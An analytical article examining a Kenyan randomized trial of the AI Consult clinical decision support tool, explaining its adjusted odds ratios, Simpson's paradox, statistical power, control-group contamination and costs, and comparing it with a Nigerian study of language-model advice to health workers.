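Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to measure what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those who didn't answer. They lost contact with 90 patients, a much smaller share than in the rollout's routine calls. Neither the patients nor the assistants knew which clinicians had the tool.

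The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing the clinician's group, and a third settled any disagreement.

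A panel of these physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and the clinicians with AI Consult did better on all three measures. Agweyu and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds in two groups. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Rating of the record | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
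| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

For example, if half of the treatment plans written without the tool had earned a good rating, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 63% of those written with it did. The result supports the rollout study's finding, and it came from a different panel and without Penda's coaching. But these physicians also worked from the notes, so the same worry applies.

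The trial found less effect on what clinicians did. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics when the clinician had AI Consult and 79% when they didn't. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked for it, against 5.5% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were those in correct use of antibiotics, prescribing for malaria or referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons included few patients, only 315 in the fever group, so they could have missed a real effect. Even so, AI Consult's instructions call for a red alert over antibiotics for viral illness, so one might have expected a larger change in prescribing for fever.

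### How a higher failure rate became a "23% decrease"

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, but the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with it.

The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer. Clinics differ in how sick their patients are and how readily they come back. If clinicians with the tool happened to see more patients at clinics with high failure rates, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

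| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients at each clinic do better with the tool. They appear to do worse with it overall because three-quarters of those seen with the tool attended clinic A, where failures are common whichever clinician treats the patient. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results, which here gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

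The mix of clinics differed greatly between patients seen with the tool and those seen without it. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 8.6% of those seen without it. Pipeline supplied 1.9% of those seen with the tool and 13% of those seen without it. At Kawangware, only 24 of 353 patients saw a clinician without the tool. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the adjustment would work as in the example. Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio for each clinic but not its failure rate, so readers can't directly check whether failures followed this pattern.

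Adjusting for the clinic is sound, since the tool could not have influenced which clinic a patient visited. Differences between individual officers are harder to estimate. The 103 officers had 196 failures in total, fewer than two each on average, so the adjustment for officers depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

Other versions of the analysis gave similar results. The odds ratio was 0.72 after further adjustment for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of this agreement comes from the method, because the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average for all of them.

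The 95% interval for the main odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise, including no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The raw figures, however, show between 1 and 2 more failures per 1,000.

NPR's story, as Michigan Public carried it, reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a model's estimate of what the decrease would have been if the two groups had worked in comparable clinics. In the raw figures, slightly more patients had treatment failures when their clinicians used the tool. The estimate is reasonable and probably a better guide than the raw figures, but most readers would take NPR's wording to mean that fewer patients were counted as having treatment failures.

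### How many patients a trial would need

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5% significance threshold. The trial's planners then multiplied the result by 1.5 because patients seen by the same officer resemble each other. The table applies the same method to smaller effects.

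| Effect to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls by half, from 2% to 1% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls by 23%, from 2% to 1.54% | 39,000 |
| Treatment failure falls by 13%, from 2% to 1.74% | 128,000 |
| Hospitalization or death falls by a quarter, from 0.4% to 0.3% | 164,000 |

The planners aimed for 9,000 patients, which included an allowance for those lost during the trial and some margin. That was enough to detect a halving of failures but far too few to detect the 23% fall that the trial estimated.

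The treatment failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what Agweyu and colleagues had assumed in planning the trial, although they write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. The trial fell short because its planners had hoped for a very large effect. Based on the rollout study, if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall by about 13%. Many failures have other causes, so the true effect could be even smaller.

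Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. NPR presented this as a figure for treatment failures, and it is close to the number needed to detect a 13% fall in them. But the trial paper's estimate of more than 100,000 patients is for rarer events such as hospitalization and death. PATH had hired two outside academics to calculate that estimate after an early safety review. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. At its enrolment rate of about 114 patients a day, reaching 139,000 would have taken more than three years.

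Benefits are hard to detect in primary care. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many patients have conditions that clear up with little or no treatment. A child with a cold will probably recover even after a poor consultation. Penda also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, so its clinicians may have had less room to improve than those elsewhere.

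### Control clinicians who had used the tool

The trial began four days after the rollout ended, so some of its control officers had probably just used the tool. The trial's statistician randomly assigned officers again, in blocks of four, six or eight, rather than keeping the rollout's two groups. But Agweyu and colleagues don't mention which officers had used version 2 before, or any pause to let its effects wear off.

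About 54% of the clinicians in the rollout had the tool. If the same clinicians took part in the trial and were reassigned without regard to whether they had used it, about 27 of the 51 control officers had just spent up to eleven weeks with the alerts. If those 27 kept half of the tool's benefit through what they had learned, the control group as a whole would already have had about a quarter of the benefit, and the trial would have measured only the other three-quarters.

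The bias could also have made the measured benefit too large, if officers in the control group had come to rely on the alerts and did worse without them than clinicians who had never used the tool. The fall in first-time red alerts during the rollout makes learning more likely than dependence, though nobody measured how these officers performed after the alerts stopped.

Some control officers had already used AI Consult. The researchers could have planned for this, because PATH (2025) announced the trial on 11 March, in the middle of the rollout. They could have balanced earlier use across the new groups. They could still compare control officers who had used the tool with those who hadn't, because Penda knows which officers had used it.

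A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult, but it affected 45 visits, too few to change the results much. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss patients, which would again make their results more alike.

### Safety and cost

Hospitalization or death followed 14 visits to clinicians with the tool (0.3%) and 17 visits to those without it (0.4%). The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with so few events its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94. The trial therefore can't rule out either a fall of more than two-thirds in the odds of these outcomes or a near doubling. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the lack of a difference doesn't prove that care with the tool is as safe. The independent reviewers' finding that the tool caused none of the serious events is more reassuring, because they examined each one.

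The model would cost Penda four US cents per patient, or about $16,000 a year for all of its 400,000 visits. Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, spending was 15 cents lower with the tool (interval 4 to 25 cents), a saving of nearly four times what the model cost.

That saving is uncertain because the researchers decided to examine spending only after the trial, and they compared several categories of medicine, which raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. They also found no change in how often feverish patients received antibiotics. The university attributes the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. A change in prescribing too small to detect among 315 feverish patients could also have appeared among all 9,347 patients.

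The four cents also cover only the calls to the model, not building and maintaining the software, training staff or the time clinicians spend reading alerts. Any savings may not go to Penda, which pays for the model. Penda runs its own pharmacies, so when a clinician prescribes a cheaper antibiotic, the patient or insurer probably saves money and Penda earns less.

### Advice without colours in Nigeria

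*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the Nigerian study in which health workers could revise their care plans after feedback from a language model. The researchers judged the advice without relying only on notes. The study included 21 community health extension workers at two clinics in Kano. These workers have a three-year diploma and usually provide basic care.

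After the worker saw a patient, a physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, so neither the worker's plan nor the model's advice affected care. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. An early software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings made after they fixed it, which covered 450 patients. They also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, to check the plans against laboratory results.

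In response to the advice, the workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of the plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them give better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing medicines fell by 2.5 percentage points and missing care instructions by 2.2, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm about half the time, and when they preferred one, they chose the original almost as often as the revision.

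After reading AI Consult's advice, workers dropped about 30 malaria tests, nearly all of which would have been negative. They added 27 tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 for urinary infection, which also found one. Treatment for the three conditions did not become noticeably more accurate.

Three academic physicians who had never met the patients then reviewed the notes for 59 of them, with two reviewing each patient.

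| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before advice | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 93% | 4 points lower, within chance |

The researchers chose these patients because the on-site ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the percentages don't apply to patients in general. The academic physicians also had more training and seem to have placed more value, perhaps rightly, on treating high blood pressure that the model had flagged. But the gap shows that a physician reading the notes can rate advice much more highly than one who has examined the patient. Both Penda studies relied on physicians reading notes to measure the quality of care.

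The Nigerian results are compatible with real gains at Penda, because AI Consult ran on a different model, with different prompts and more independent clinicians. Penda's clinicians could also change their patients' care, whereas the Kano workers wrote plans that nobody would carry out. The Nigerian results do weaken the case for relying on clinicians' approval, since the Kano workers were about as enthusiastic as Penda's clinicians.

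The advice in Kano had no severity levels. Abaluck and colleagues asked the model for two or three short, high-priority points, but it averaged 3.8 recommendations per patient, all in one message. They had another model judge whether each recommendation would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer, barely more than the 53% expected if workers had chosen at random.

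Severity levels might have spared workers some of the worst advice by keeping minor suggestions about tests in the background. Recommendations about tests moved the plan away from the physician's more often than towards it, while general advice to the patient was much more reliable. But colours based on severity only rank problems by importance, and a model can be wrong about serious problems too. Poor information only partly explained the bad recommendations. When the researchers gave the model the physician's observations instead of the worker's, it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

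Abaluck and colleagues tested advice against no advice, so their study doesn't show whether colours would have changed the result. The Penda studies also didn't compare green, yellow and red with another alert design, such as a single list of comments or a pop-up for every problem. Except for those affected by the software error, clinicians in the comparison groups saw no AI Consult alerts, so any benefit is the combined effect of the model, prompts, timing and display.
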